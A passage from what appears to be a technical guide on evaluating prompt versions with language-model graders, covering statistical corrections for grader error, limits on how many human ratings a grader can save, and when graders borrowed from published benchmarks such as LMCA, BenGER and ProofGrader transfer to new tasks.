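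In simulations, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whereas ordinary intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did. But their intervals are wide. On real Chatbot Arena votes, the intervals for six models were 18 to 27 points wide. Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 human ratings are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, but the corrected rate in that example is exactly zero, so cutting the interval off at zero removes about half of it. For the statute prompt, a 10-point interval would take about 270 human ratings, even with unlimited LLM grading.

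The correction assumes that the grader has the same $s$ and $t$ on the new prompt's answers as on the rated ones, but the share of good answers can differ.

This assumption makes the correction nearly useless for deciding which of two prompts is better. If the team uses the same $s$ and $t$ for both, the corrected difference is the measured difference divided by the positive number $s+t-1$, so the same prompt still leads. In the earlier example, the grader passed 62.1% of prompt A's answers and 67.5% of prompt B's, although A was better by 2 points. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 72.0% and 78.6%, which increases B's false lead from 5.4 points to 6.6.

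### Prediction-powered inference

A team can avoid the assumption by having people rate a random sample of the new prompt's own outputs. *Prediction-powered inference*, a general statistical method from 2023, takes the grader's average over many outputs and adds the average gap between human and grader on a few. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate as

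$$\hat S_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - g_j), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\text{Var}(g)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-g)}{n},$$

where $N$ outputs have only a grader's score and $n$ others have both scores.

Suppose the grader passes 64% of 2,000 answers. On another 100 answers, it passes 62 and a lawyer accepts 72, a difference of 10 percentage points. Adding this difference to the grader's pass rate on the 2,000 answers gives an estimate of the lawyer's acceptance rate, $64 + 10 = 74\%$.

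The fire-safety results supply the numbers for the standard error. The difference $h - g$ was 1 for the 10.8% of answers that the grader wrongly rejected, −1 for the 0.9% that it wrongly accepted, and 0 for the rest, so its variance is $0.117 - 0.099^2 \approx 0.107$. The variance of the grader's marks is 0.235. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.235}{2000} + \frac{0.107}{100}} \approx 0.0345,$$

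just under 3.5 points, compared with 4.5 points for the lawyer's 100 ratings alone. Reaching the same precision without the grader would take about 170 ratings.

The gain depends on having many more inputs than ratings. The statute team has only 200 questions, and if a lawyer rated the answers to half of them, the standard error would be 5.9 points, which is larger than if the team ignored the grader. To prevent this, the team can take $\lambda$ times the estimate above plus $1-\lambda$ times the plain human average, choosing the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance. With the best $\lambda$ for each set, the standard error is 3.8 points for the 200 questions and 3.0 points for the larger set, where the lawyer's 100 ratings now give about the same precision as 220 ratings would without the grader.

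You can't safely reuse the gap between human and grader scores for another prompt, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. If the next prompt is right 95% of the time, the grader has more good answers to wrongly reject, so the true gap grows from 10 to 14 points and an estimate using the old gap is about 4 points too low. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that prediction-powered inference is biased in this situation, while the pass-rate correction is not.

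To compare two prompts, a lawyer can rate both answers to each sampled question, and the team can apply the same formula to the differences. The grader will probably reduce the number of human ratings needed by less than it does when scoring a single prompt. Suppose the two prompts truly get different marks on 16% of the questions, and the grader's errors on the two answers are unrelated. Then 100 rated pairs combined with the grader's scores give an estimate about as precise as 150 rated pairs alone would, at most, however many pairs the grader scores. Errors on two answers to the same question are probably related, which would help. Dorner and colleagues note that the best weights for estimating each score are not the best for estimating the difference, and that choosing new weights for every pair can produce a circular ranking, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

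### The limit on what a grader can save

Better statistics can't push the savings much further. Dorner and colleagues proved that for pass/fail scores, no unbiased method using the same data has a lower variance than the weighted version. The most it can do is multiply the value of each human rating by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the human marks. The fire-safety grader has a $\rho^2$ of 0.57, so 100 ratings are never worth more than about 234, even if the grader scores a million answers.

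The paper's main result applies when the grader agrees with people on at least half the outputs, but on no larger a share than the assistant gets right. Then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, and the grader can save at most half of the human ratings.

Counting false alarms shows why. Every bad output is either caught by the grader or missed. Every grader error is either a missed bad output or a false alarm, meaning a good output that the grader fails. If the grader makes at least as many errors as there are bad outputs, it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches bad outputs. So at most half of its failing marks are deserved. Let $c$ be the share of failing marks that are deserved, $f$ the share of outputs that are bad, and $r$ the share that the grader fails. For a grader that is better than chance,

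$$\rho^2 = \frac{c-f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{t-r}{1-r}.$$

The second fraction is at most 1 and the first is at most $c$, so $\rho^2$ can't exceed $c$, which is at most one half.

The limit does not apply to the fire-safety grader because, when it had the official answers to compare with, it agreed with people on 88% of the answers, while the assistant got 72% right. But the grader helps less as the prompt improves, and the limit can apply again. In the earlier case where 95% of the assistant's answers are correct, the grader's 86% agreement with people is below the assistant's accuracy, and 100 human ratings are worth at most 126.

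In experiments, the savings in human ratings usually stayed below the twofold limit, even when its condition did not hold. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the researchers used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The grader more than doubled the value of each human rating only when a leading 2024 model marked Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 nearly doubled that value for some models but never reached double for any. Using the grader's probability for each answer instead of a single choice helped a little.

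The theorem still holds for newer models, but whether its condition is met depends on which grader is paired with which assistant. A team that grades a cheap assistant with a much stronger model may save more than half of its human ratings. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues proved a looser limit. If the grader makes a fraction $\epsilon$ as many mistakes as the assistant, it can multiply the value of a human rating by at most $2/\epsilon$. The proofs also assume that the team picks outputs for rating at random. Sampling separately within types of question could do somewhat better, but when the researchers split MMLU into its 57 subjects, the value of a rating rarely more than doubled within a subject.

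### Estimating grader error and prompt quality together

The regression that Dubois and colleagues recommend for detecting a shift in the grader's strictness can also correct its scores. It estimates the boundaries between the ten scores from the data, so the step from 5 to 6 needn't equal the step from 9 to 10. The fit is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each effect. In one example, a researcher and a grader both score two models' answers to 50 questions. The fit attributes the lower scores to a strict grader and still shows that one model is better than the other.

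The method can also explain poor agreement. In another example, Krippendorff's alpha between the raters is below zero, which suggests that they hardly agree. The fit shows that the graders are consistently stricter than the humans, and alpha rises substantially once the method subtracts each rater's strictness.

How much the grader's scores add to the human ratings depends on the term that lets the grader's strictness vary between prompts. Leaving this term out of the regression means treating the grader's comparison of two prompts as equivalent to a person's. If the term can take any value, the estimate of which prompt people prefer depends almost entirely on the human ratings. The Bayesian fit is a compromise that starts by assuming the term is probably small and revises that assumption as ratings come in. With few ratings, the result partly reflects the starting assumption. The simulated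 examples don't show whether this compromise works with real graders.

Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, combine many graders with a few human ratings, and they do have real data. They assume that a small number $L$ of hidden skills explains all the scores. The quality of system $m$ on input $i$, in the eyes of rater $r$, is

$$\Psi_{m,i,r} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Theta_{m,l}\,A_{i,l}\,\Gamma_{r,l},$$

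where $\Theta$ measures how good the system is at each skill, $A$ how much the input calls for it, and $\Gamma$ how much the rater cares about it. This is a *tensor factorisation*, which breaks a three-way table of scores into three smaller tables.

The program first uses the graders' plentiful scores to fit the skills of the systems and the demands of the inputs. It then freezes those values and uses the human ratings only to find the human weights. With $L = 10$, a few hundred ratings are enough to estimate the ten weights and a few cut-offs between scores. Unlike a vote, the method can use a grader that consistently gives high scores to outputs people dislike, by giving its scores a negative weight.

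The researchers tested this on three sets of human judgments:

| Benchmark | Human judgments | Systems | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko (images from text) | about 18,000 comparisons | 4 | 8 |
| BigGen Bench (text) | 2,780 scores | 4 | 15 |
| LMArena (chatbots) | nearly 5,000 votes | 10 | 24 |

On all three, it predicted unseen human judgments better than methods that used only human ratings. On the first two, a tenth of the ratings was enough to tell some of the systems apart within narrow categories, such as images with several groups of objects to count.

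In the test most relevant to prompt iteration, Maia Polo and colleagues left out all the human ratings of one system and predicted its results from the graders' scores. The predictions were close to the truth, and on the two benchmarks with pairwise comparisons, the predicted winner was usually correct. A team would want to do the same with a new version of its prompt, but the systems in these tests were different models, often far apart in quality, rather than successive prompts on one model. The prediction also assumes that people weigh the same hidden skills when judging the new system's outputs as they did when judging the old ones. If a new prompt introduces a fault that no grader detects, the graders' scores will not reflect it.

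In simulations, using twenty graders with the same bias did no harm as long as they differed in other ways. The error roughly doubled when the graders were nearly copies of one another and measured something largely unrelated to human preferences. When human ratings were plentiful, the simplest confidence intervals were too narrow, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 85% of the time. Refitting everything on resampled data fixed most of this problem but made the intervals about a fifth wider.

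### Why a correction expires

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a correction measured on one system's answers is applied to another's. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions and wrote out their reasoning. A grader saw the reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. The correct answers were known, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth.

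A third of the questions served to measure the grader's errors. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only Qwen's answers to these questions, like a team that has ratings for its current prompt but not for the new one. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
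| Raw grader scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Pass-rate correction, measured on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Pass-rate correction, measured on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered inference, on each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the grader recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The raw scores therefore put the better model well behind, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. For a new prompt with true pass rate $\pi'$ and error rates $s'$ and $t'$, the old correction misses by

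$$\frac{\pi'(s'-s) - (1-\pi')(t'-t)}{s+t-1}.$$

Because the correction divides by $s+t-1$, using a weak grader is especially risky. In biology, $s+t-1$ was only 0.38 for Qwen's answers, so the correction magnified any mismatch about 2.6 times. With the fire-safety grader, the correction magnifies a mismatch only 1.2 times, but if the grader's sensitivity rises from 0.85 to 0.90 on the new prompt's answers, the corrected 79% should still be 75%.

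Prediction-powered inference was the only method that correctly showed Gemma ahead in biology, and it used no more ratings than the shared correction. However, it overstated Gemma's lead threefold. Fiedler attributes the overestimate to the grader's poor quality. A second grader gave almost the same overestimate with the same rated questions, so an unlucky selection of questions may also have contributed.

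Fiedler recommends measuring $s+t-1$ separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A large difference is a good reason not to use the same correction for both systems, but a small one doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still indicated with high confidence that Qwen was ahead, even though the two models were practically equal.

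Two prompts on the same model usually produce more similar answers than two different models do, so a correction may stay accurate for longer than these results suggest. It is probably more accurate after a one-sentence change than after an optimiser's complete rewrite. None of these studies measured how quickly a correction becomes inaccurate as the prompt changes, and checking this takes many ratings. With 100 rated answers per prompt, about 72 of them good, the team could reliably detect a change in sensitivity only if it was about 17 points or more, but a 10-point change was enough to reverse the order of prompts A and B.

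Measuring error rates separately for different types of output can make a correction last longer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of this for graders whose accuracy is uneven. Suppose the fire-safety grader recognises 80% of correct answers that are detailed and 95% of those that are brief. If two thirds of prompt A's correct answers are detailed, the grader's overall sensitivity for that prompt is 85%. If all of prompt B's correct answers are brief, its sensitivity for prompt B is 95%. A correction with separate rates for detailed and brief answers would handle both prompts. However, it only works for differences that the team thought to record, and each group has fewer of the human ratings.

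Otherwise the team needs new ratings. At the earlier rate of three minutes per answer, 100 ratings for each of fifteen prompt versions would take 75 hours, half as long as having a lawyer rate all 200 answers to every version. The results would still be too imprecise to choose between neighbouring versions. Confirming a gain of 4 points by human rating alone takes about 780 questions if 16% of them get a different mark under the two versions. Even if using a grader halved the number of questions, the lawyer would have to read two answers to each of 390 questions, which takes 39 hours. The team would do better to use raw grader scores while revising the prompt and save the human ratings for comparing the first version with the last, where the difference should be largest.

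Replacing the grader takes much less work than replacing the prompt. The human ratings are of the outputs, so they remain valid, and the team only has to run the new grader on the same outputs to measure its errors.

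## When a grader built for one benchmark can serve another task

A team without its own human ratings can save a lot of work by using a grader from a published benchmark. Such a *borrowed grader* usually comes with a figure for its agreement with experts, but that figure may not hold for the team's own task.

### What a team borrows

A grader's agreement figure applies to the combination of one model and one rubric, perhaps with example ratings and a pass threshold, on one set of outputs. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on German law exam cases and had GPT-5.4-mini grade the solutions. The grader receives the case, a reference solution and the solution to be marked. It awards up to 100 points across ten criteria, and a solution passes with 50. Its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three blind human reviews, and its pass/fail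 marks had a kappa of 0.60.

The team's fire-safety assistant also applies statutes to facts, but the rubric rewards an exam style that puts the conclusion last, and someone who asks whether a building needs sprinklers wants the answer first. The pass mark comes from a federal regulation on grading law students, whose scale is so strict that about 30% fail the first state exam. Nagl and colleagues warn against generalizing their scores to other jurisdictions. They also validated the rubric and the grading prompt only as a pair, so if the team rewrites the rubric for South Korean petitions, the kappa of 0.60 will no longer apply to its grader.

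Changing the model can also make a grader perform worse. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoMetrics* that graders they had built with one model did worse when another model ran them. Sometimes a team has to change models because the provider has shut the original one down.

Published agreement is therefore a reason to try a grader. How far it carries over depends on four conditions:

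- "Good" means the same thing in both tasks.
- The outputs have similar authors, lengths and ranges of quality.
- The grader gets the same reference information.
- The team uses the scores for the same purpose, either to rank outputs or to judge their absolute level.

### LMCA and the review of research drafts

Suppose a research group is improving a prompt that makes a language model review drafts of papers on AI safety and philosophy. There are no reference answers, and expert readers have little time. The nearest benchmark is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which tests how well models judge objections to a text. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) described an early version. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the benchmark had grown to 560 texts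 and 1,461 critiques of them, with 2,140 expert ratings. The raters score objections rather than conclusions, because people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good.

They score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. *Centrality* is how much weaker the text would be if the claims the critique attacks were false, and *strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims. The others are correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (content that adds nothing to the argument), whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and an overall rating. The overall rating starts from strength times centrality and moves up or down for insight, clarity and errors. For example, a critique that scores 0.5 on both strength and centrality would start at 0.25.

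One text in the dataset tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, since the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

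The ratings are unusually careful. Emery Cooper rated almost all the critiques, normally without seeing where they came from, and spent about 5 to 15 minutes on each short one. Other researchers rated samples, and the raters discussed their large disagreements. As a test, four people rated 52 critiques, two others rated some of them, and the group then discussed them for seven to eight hours. On a measure that combines the dimensions, their first ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and GPT-5's differed by 0.17. Still, the ratings are largely one person's application of one rubric, and other experts might weigh intuitions differently.

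Cooper and colleagues score a new critique by giving the grader the rubric and the existing critiques of the same text, usually only a handful, with their ratings. They call the scores "fairly accurate" but give no figure. Examples from the same text probably help a lot, because the raters' hardest disagreements were about how to interpret a critique or the text it attacked. A rated example shows the grader which reading of the text the experts settled on.

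A new draft has no rated critiques, so the group can't reuse this part of the package. Three rated examples for each of 40 drafts would require 120 ratings, which would take 10 to 30 hours at LMCA's rate for short texts and longer for papers. The group could leave out the examples, but it would then be using a different grader from the one Cooper and colleagues describe.

Much of the rubric would carry over to grading reviews, because a good review, like a good LMCA critique, attacks claims that matter and says something specific. The rubric gives a 0 to a bare complaint that the text "does not justify its claims" and to an appeal to what most philosophers think, both of which are common faults in reviews too.

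In other respects, a useful review differs from a strong critique. An honest reviewer says so if a draft is sound, but that would score 0 under LMCA's rubric, so the group would end up favouring prompts that make the reviewer find fault. A strict rater might also count advice on how to repair an argument as dead weight, because it doesn't refute the argument. The raters relied on their own guess when an empirical claim was hard to check, whereas a reviewer of an experimental paper has to check such claims. The group could sensibly use the rubric to score each objection in a review separately, and have people judge whether the whole review would help the author.

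### Graders that ignore a new definition

Rewriting the rubric to describe a good review only works if the grader applies the new rubric, and evidence from safety grading suggests that it may not. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 graders mark user requests as safe or unsafe under different written definitions. One changed definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help.

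On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the graders changed about 5%. Leaving the definition out had almost no effect on their accuracy, which suggests that they were applying the idea of safety they learned in training rather than the definitions they were given.

The graders could understand the definitions. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" and removed every reference to safety, the graders followed the changes more than twice as well, though still not fully. Most of them also coped with an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. (The Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya were exceptions, and misclassified 15 to 45% of one set of requests that were harmful but had nothing to do with sport.)

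Graders may be more flexible about what makes a good review than about what is safe, because developers train models heavily on safety. The research group can easily check this by scoring the same reviews with the rubric, without it, and with one of its criteria reversed. If the scores hardly change, the model is using its own standard, and rewriting the rubric won't help, though neutral labels might.

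The same study had better results with new facts. In a set of English requests built around slang and events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the graders' average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, by 0.06. The graders used new information where they had no strong prior judgment. A rubric for a specialised task may therefore work best when it defines terms that are new to the model, and worst when it redefines familiar ones.

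### Outputs by a different author

Half of the critiques in the 2025 version of LMCA came from language models (478 of 951). Cooper and colleagues point out that these are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. So a grader could do well on the benchmark partly by recognising who wrote each critique. Recognising authorship would not help the research group, since a model writes all of its reviews.

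A result from August 2026 shows how a grader can fail on such outputs. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, on LMCA's ratings. Before training, the researchers had it score held-out critiques that the expert considered worthless, meaning 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Untrained grader's average | Scored 0.9 or above, untrained | Scored 0.9 or above, trained |
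|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained grader scored both groups far too highly, and was nearly three times as likely to give top marks to a worthless critique if a model had written it. This gap is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain because the percentages amount to about 17 critiques against 4, on one split of the data.

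The grader may have rewarded fluency and confidence rather than quality. The selection of critiques may also explain the result. The dataset's builders chose some of the model-written critiques because earlier graders had given them high or conflicting scores, so critiques that graders misjudge are overrepresented. The 29% figure is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary model-written text, but it may be closer to what a team should expect after many rounds of keeping the prompt with the highest grader score.

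Training on a few hundred ratings removed these errors. Across five different splits, it closed about half of the gap in ranking error between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, and the gain held when the researchers had the critiques reworded. But the table covers only weak critiques, so it can't show whether the trained grader still rates a good model-written critique highly. The grader may have learned to give low ratings to anything that reads like a model's work. The training and test critiques also come from the same dataset, in which model-written critiques are usually weak.

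The German law study compared a grader's performance on human-written and model-written solutions. Nagl and colleagues used the alternative annotator test described earlier to check whether GPT-5.4-mini's grades came at least as close as the blind reviewers' grades to those of each task's creator. The grader passed against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions but against none on model-written solutions, which matter more because the benchmark is meant to rank models.

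The samples are too small to draw firm conclusions from this result. Only 15 of the human-graded solutions came from models. With three blind reviews each, that is about nine per reviewer, and the test needs 50 to 100, so even a good grader could have failed. The drop in correlation with the reviewers, from 0.76 to 0.64, could easily be chance with so few solutions. All six graders the researchers tried did worse on the model-written solutions, but this adds little evidence because all six marked the same 15. Still, neither this study nor the LMCA result gives a team any reason to assume that agreement measured on human writing will hold for a model's.

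### Reference information

Reusing a grader on another task is safest when it only has to compare a short answer with a correct one. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark answers from two datasets of maths problems, two of factual questions and one of reading comprehension. Two people marked a sample of 400 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Kappa was 0.97 between the grader and one person, 0.93 between the grader and the other, and 0.95 between the two people.

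The raters were the study's own authors, and the sample had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which tends to raise kappa. Even so, one grader did the same job on five datasets about as well as a person. The subject hardly matters when the reference answer is enough to decide whether a response is correct. A team whose assistant gives short factual answers can reuse such a grader with little risk if it has the correct answers.

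Mathematical proofs are harder to grade than final answers, because a valid proof may take a different route from the reference solution. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) has a separate grader for each. The grader for final answers mainly has to recognise the same answer in a different format. For proofs, the paper offers an automatic grader as a reasonable proxy for testing future models on the same problems, but relies on human experts for all its main results.

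Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much a proof grader depends on its reference information. They collected 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts marked them from 0 to 7. For every problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro had turned the reference solution into a marking scheme that lists the steps that earn points, common deductions and things that earn nothing. The researchers then gave graders both documents, one of them or neither. These are the average errors in points:

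| Grader | Solution and scheme | Scheme only | Solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

ProofGrader, the version Ma and colleagues recommend, runs o3 several times with both documents and combines the scores. Its error is 0.93. With neither document, all six models they tested were too lenient, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. Experts had given half of the proofs 1 point or less, so this much leniency makes many failed proofs look partly successful. A team that borrowed only ProofGrader's model and instructions would have a much less accurate grader than the published one.

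The marking scheme raises the grader's agreement with the experts partly because the experts used the same scheme to mark the proofs. If they gave two points for a certain step, for example, a grader with the scheme can do the same. On another task, a scheme will raise agreement this much only if the human raters use it too.

ProofGrader can still move to new competition problems fairly easily, because a model can write a marking scheme for any problem that has a solution. Experts judged about 85% of the generated schemes reasonable. The grading instructions have to leave room for other approaches, and a similar grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tells the grader to treat the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script". An open research question has no solution to write a scheme from. The group reviewing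 drafts is in that position, so it should expect its grader to be closer to the last column of the table than to the first.

### From marking proofs to training a model

According to a conference poster by Ma and colleagues, a team from several universities and companies used ProofGrader's rubric grading as the reward for training QED-Nano, a small model that writes Olympiad proofs. The subject and scale stayed the same, but the proofs now came from QED-Nano, and the scores were used to train it.

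The best evidence for this kind of use comes from a selection experiment. The researchers generated 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025 and had different graders pick the best one. Human experts gave ProofGrader's picks an average of 4.14 points. A perfect selector would have averaged 4.62, and a grader that could only mark proofs right or wrong averaged 2.48. ProofGrader's finer scale helps because a pass/fail grader can't choose between two proofs that both fail.

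This is good evidence for using the grader to pick the best of 16 proofs, but much weaker evidence for using it in training, where a model produces thousands of proofs and is adjusted after each batch to score higher. The 435 rated proofs came from three strong models that nobody had trained against this grader. A much smaller model in training may learn to write proofs unlike any of them, and only human marks on its later proofs would show whether the grader was still scoring correctly.

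### Ranking and absolute level

A grader can rank outputs well even when its individual scores are inaccurate. LMCA's headline score is a correlation with the experts' average rating, according to Epoch AI, and a correlation does not measure whether a grader is too generous. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that only a few leading models had a lower squared error on the overall rating than a trivial rule that gave every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3. The same models were much better at ranking critiques. When ranking two critiques of the same text, GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

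This suits the research group, which wants to compare two prompts' reviews of the same draft. The group would have a problem if it sent authors every review that scored above 0.7, because the grader's 0.7 may not match an expert's.

Teams can try to fix the level by *calibrating* the scores. If a score is meant to be the probability that an answer is correct, then 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct. *Platt scaling* is a common correction that replaces each score $s$ with

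$$g(s) = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\big),$$

where $\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, $\sigma$ is the inverse function, and $a$ and $b$ are two numbers fitted to human or other trusted labels. *Temperature scaling* fits a single number $T$, with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted such corrections on one task and applied them to another. They used eight small open models as graders and eight tasks, from school maths to summarisation, which made 448 combinations. The table shows how often a correction left the scores less accurate than no correction at all:

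| Correction | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

The 34% and 9% figures, which make the most quotable comparison, come from different corrections. Fresh labels clearly help Platt scaling but improve temperature scaling only slightly, and most of the benefit comes simply from choosing the correction with fewer parameters. With four newer and somewhat larger graders, the borrowed Platt correction did harm in 55% of cases. Most of the labels came from fixed rules and none came from people, so the study shows how corrections transfer between tasks but not how well these graders agree with human judgment.

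Reusing a pass threshold from another task can do more harm than reusing a correction. Afrin and Shihab accepted any answer that scored at least 0.5. Applying a Platt correction fitted on the other tasks then cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the overall decision loss by more than 40%, although the same kind of correction had made the probabilities slightly more accurate on average.

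A correction that always maps higher scores to higher values keeps single outputs in the same order, but it can change which of two prompts has the higher average. Suppose prompt A's two outputs both score 0.6, and prompt B's score 0.9 and 0.2. A leads by 0.60 to 0.55. A Platt correction with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, which only makes the grader stricter, changes the averages to 0.36 and 0.43, so B leads. A team that compares averages therefore needs the spacing of the scores to be roughly right, as well as their order. Counting how often each prompt's output wins on the same input avoids this problem but ignores the size of the differences.

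### Adapting a grader with fewer than 100 ratings

A team can also start with published graders and use a few of its own ratings to decide which to keep. Ryan and colleagues built a system called AutoMetrics that does this automatically. A language model first writes 17 new graders for the task, most of which use a single criterion or a short rubric. The system adds 48 published metrics, some of which are simple formulas, and picks the 30 candidates that look most relevant. It then fits a regression to the human ratings, keeps the five candidates with the largest weights, and combines their scores.

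To test it, the researchers used two tasks for which the bank held purpose-built metrics and three for which it held none. The figures are rank correlations (Kendall's $\tau$) with human judgments, with Qwen3-32B as the model behind the graders:

| Task | Best published metric | Plain LLM grader | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences (purpose-built metrics) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
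| Chatbot helpfulness (purpose-built metrics) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code completion | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel planning | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Published metrics nearly kept up on the tasks they were made for. They fell well behind on product descriptions and travel plans, even though the researchers had used human ratings to choose the best one for each task. On code completion, however, a borrowed metric beat the plain grader. AutoMetrics scored highest on every task in this table, but when the graders ran on GPT-4o-mini, its correlation on travel planning was about zero, below the plain grader's 0.20.

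Including published metrics could also make results worse when there were few ratings. With 37 rated travel plans to learn from, the system did better on the development data with newly written graders alone (0.43) than with the whole bank (0.33), probably because some of the published metrics matched those few ratings by luck. Ryan and colleagues therefore leave the bank out when a user has fewer than 80 ratings. Accuracy levelled off at around 80 ratings in their experiments, so a team can adapt a grader without thousands of ratings, though 20 are unlikely to help much.

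The researchers also used GEPA, the optimiser described at the start, to improve an airline assistant's prompt, with either the true success rate or the AutoMetrics grader as the score. Success on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 68% with the true rate and to 72% with AutoMetrics. The last two results differ by one task, which suggests that the adapted grader was about as useful as the true rate over 2,000 trial runs. The researchers had built the grader from true success scores on the 25 training tasks, and such scores are much cleaner than people's opinions of a review. Some of its five components had picked up quirks of those few tasks, and a filter removed two of the five.

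### A transfer test

The research group can check whether a borrowed grader suits its reviews by having two people rate 100 of them. The sample needs to come from the group's own prompts and include enough bad reviews, because the group can learn little about either from benchmark outputs.

1. The group picks 40 drafts. Its weakest prompt, perhaps the original one-sentence instruction, and its strongest prompt each produce a review of every draft. The weak prompt supplies bad reviews, and the strong one supplies the kind that the grader will have to judge from now on.
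2. From a larger pool of unrated reviews, it adds 20 that the grader scored 0.9 or higher. Worthless but fluent reviews are most likely to turn up here. These 20 stay out of the averages, because the grader itself selected them.
3. Somebody removes the prompt names, gives all the reviews the same formatting and shuffles them. Without this step, a rater could recognise a prompt by its headings.
4. Two people who didn't write the prompts rate every review independently, using the group's own definition of a good review. They don't see the grader's scores.
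5. The group runs the borrowed grader and, for comparison, a plain grader whose rubric is the same definition. If the borrowed one is no better, there is no reason to use it.

At 15 minutes per review, this takes each rater 25 hours, plus the time to read the drafts. The ratings remain useful for testing other graders later.

The results determine how the grader can be used. *Rough screening*, which means dropping clearly poor prompts before anyone reads their output, requires the least of the grader. It has to score the strong prompt well above the weak one, as the raters do, and it must not reject good reviews. If it rejects none of 30 good reviews, its true rate of rejecting good reviews is probably below 10%. Overrating poor reviews matters less at this stage, because a person will read whatever passes. But if the raters find six or more of the 20 top-scoring reviews worthless, the grader's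 highest scores are too unreliable to use for choosing the best review.

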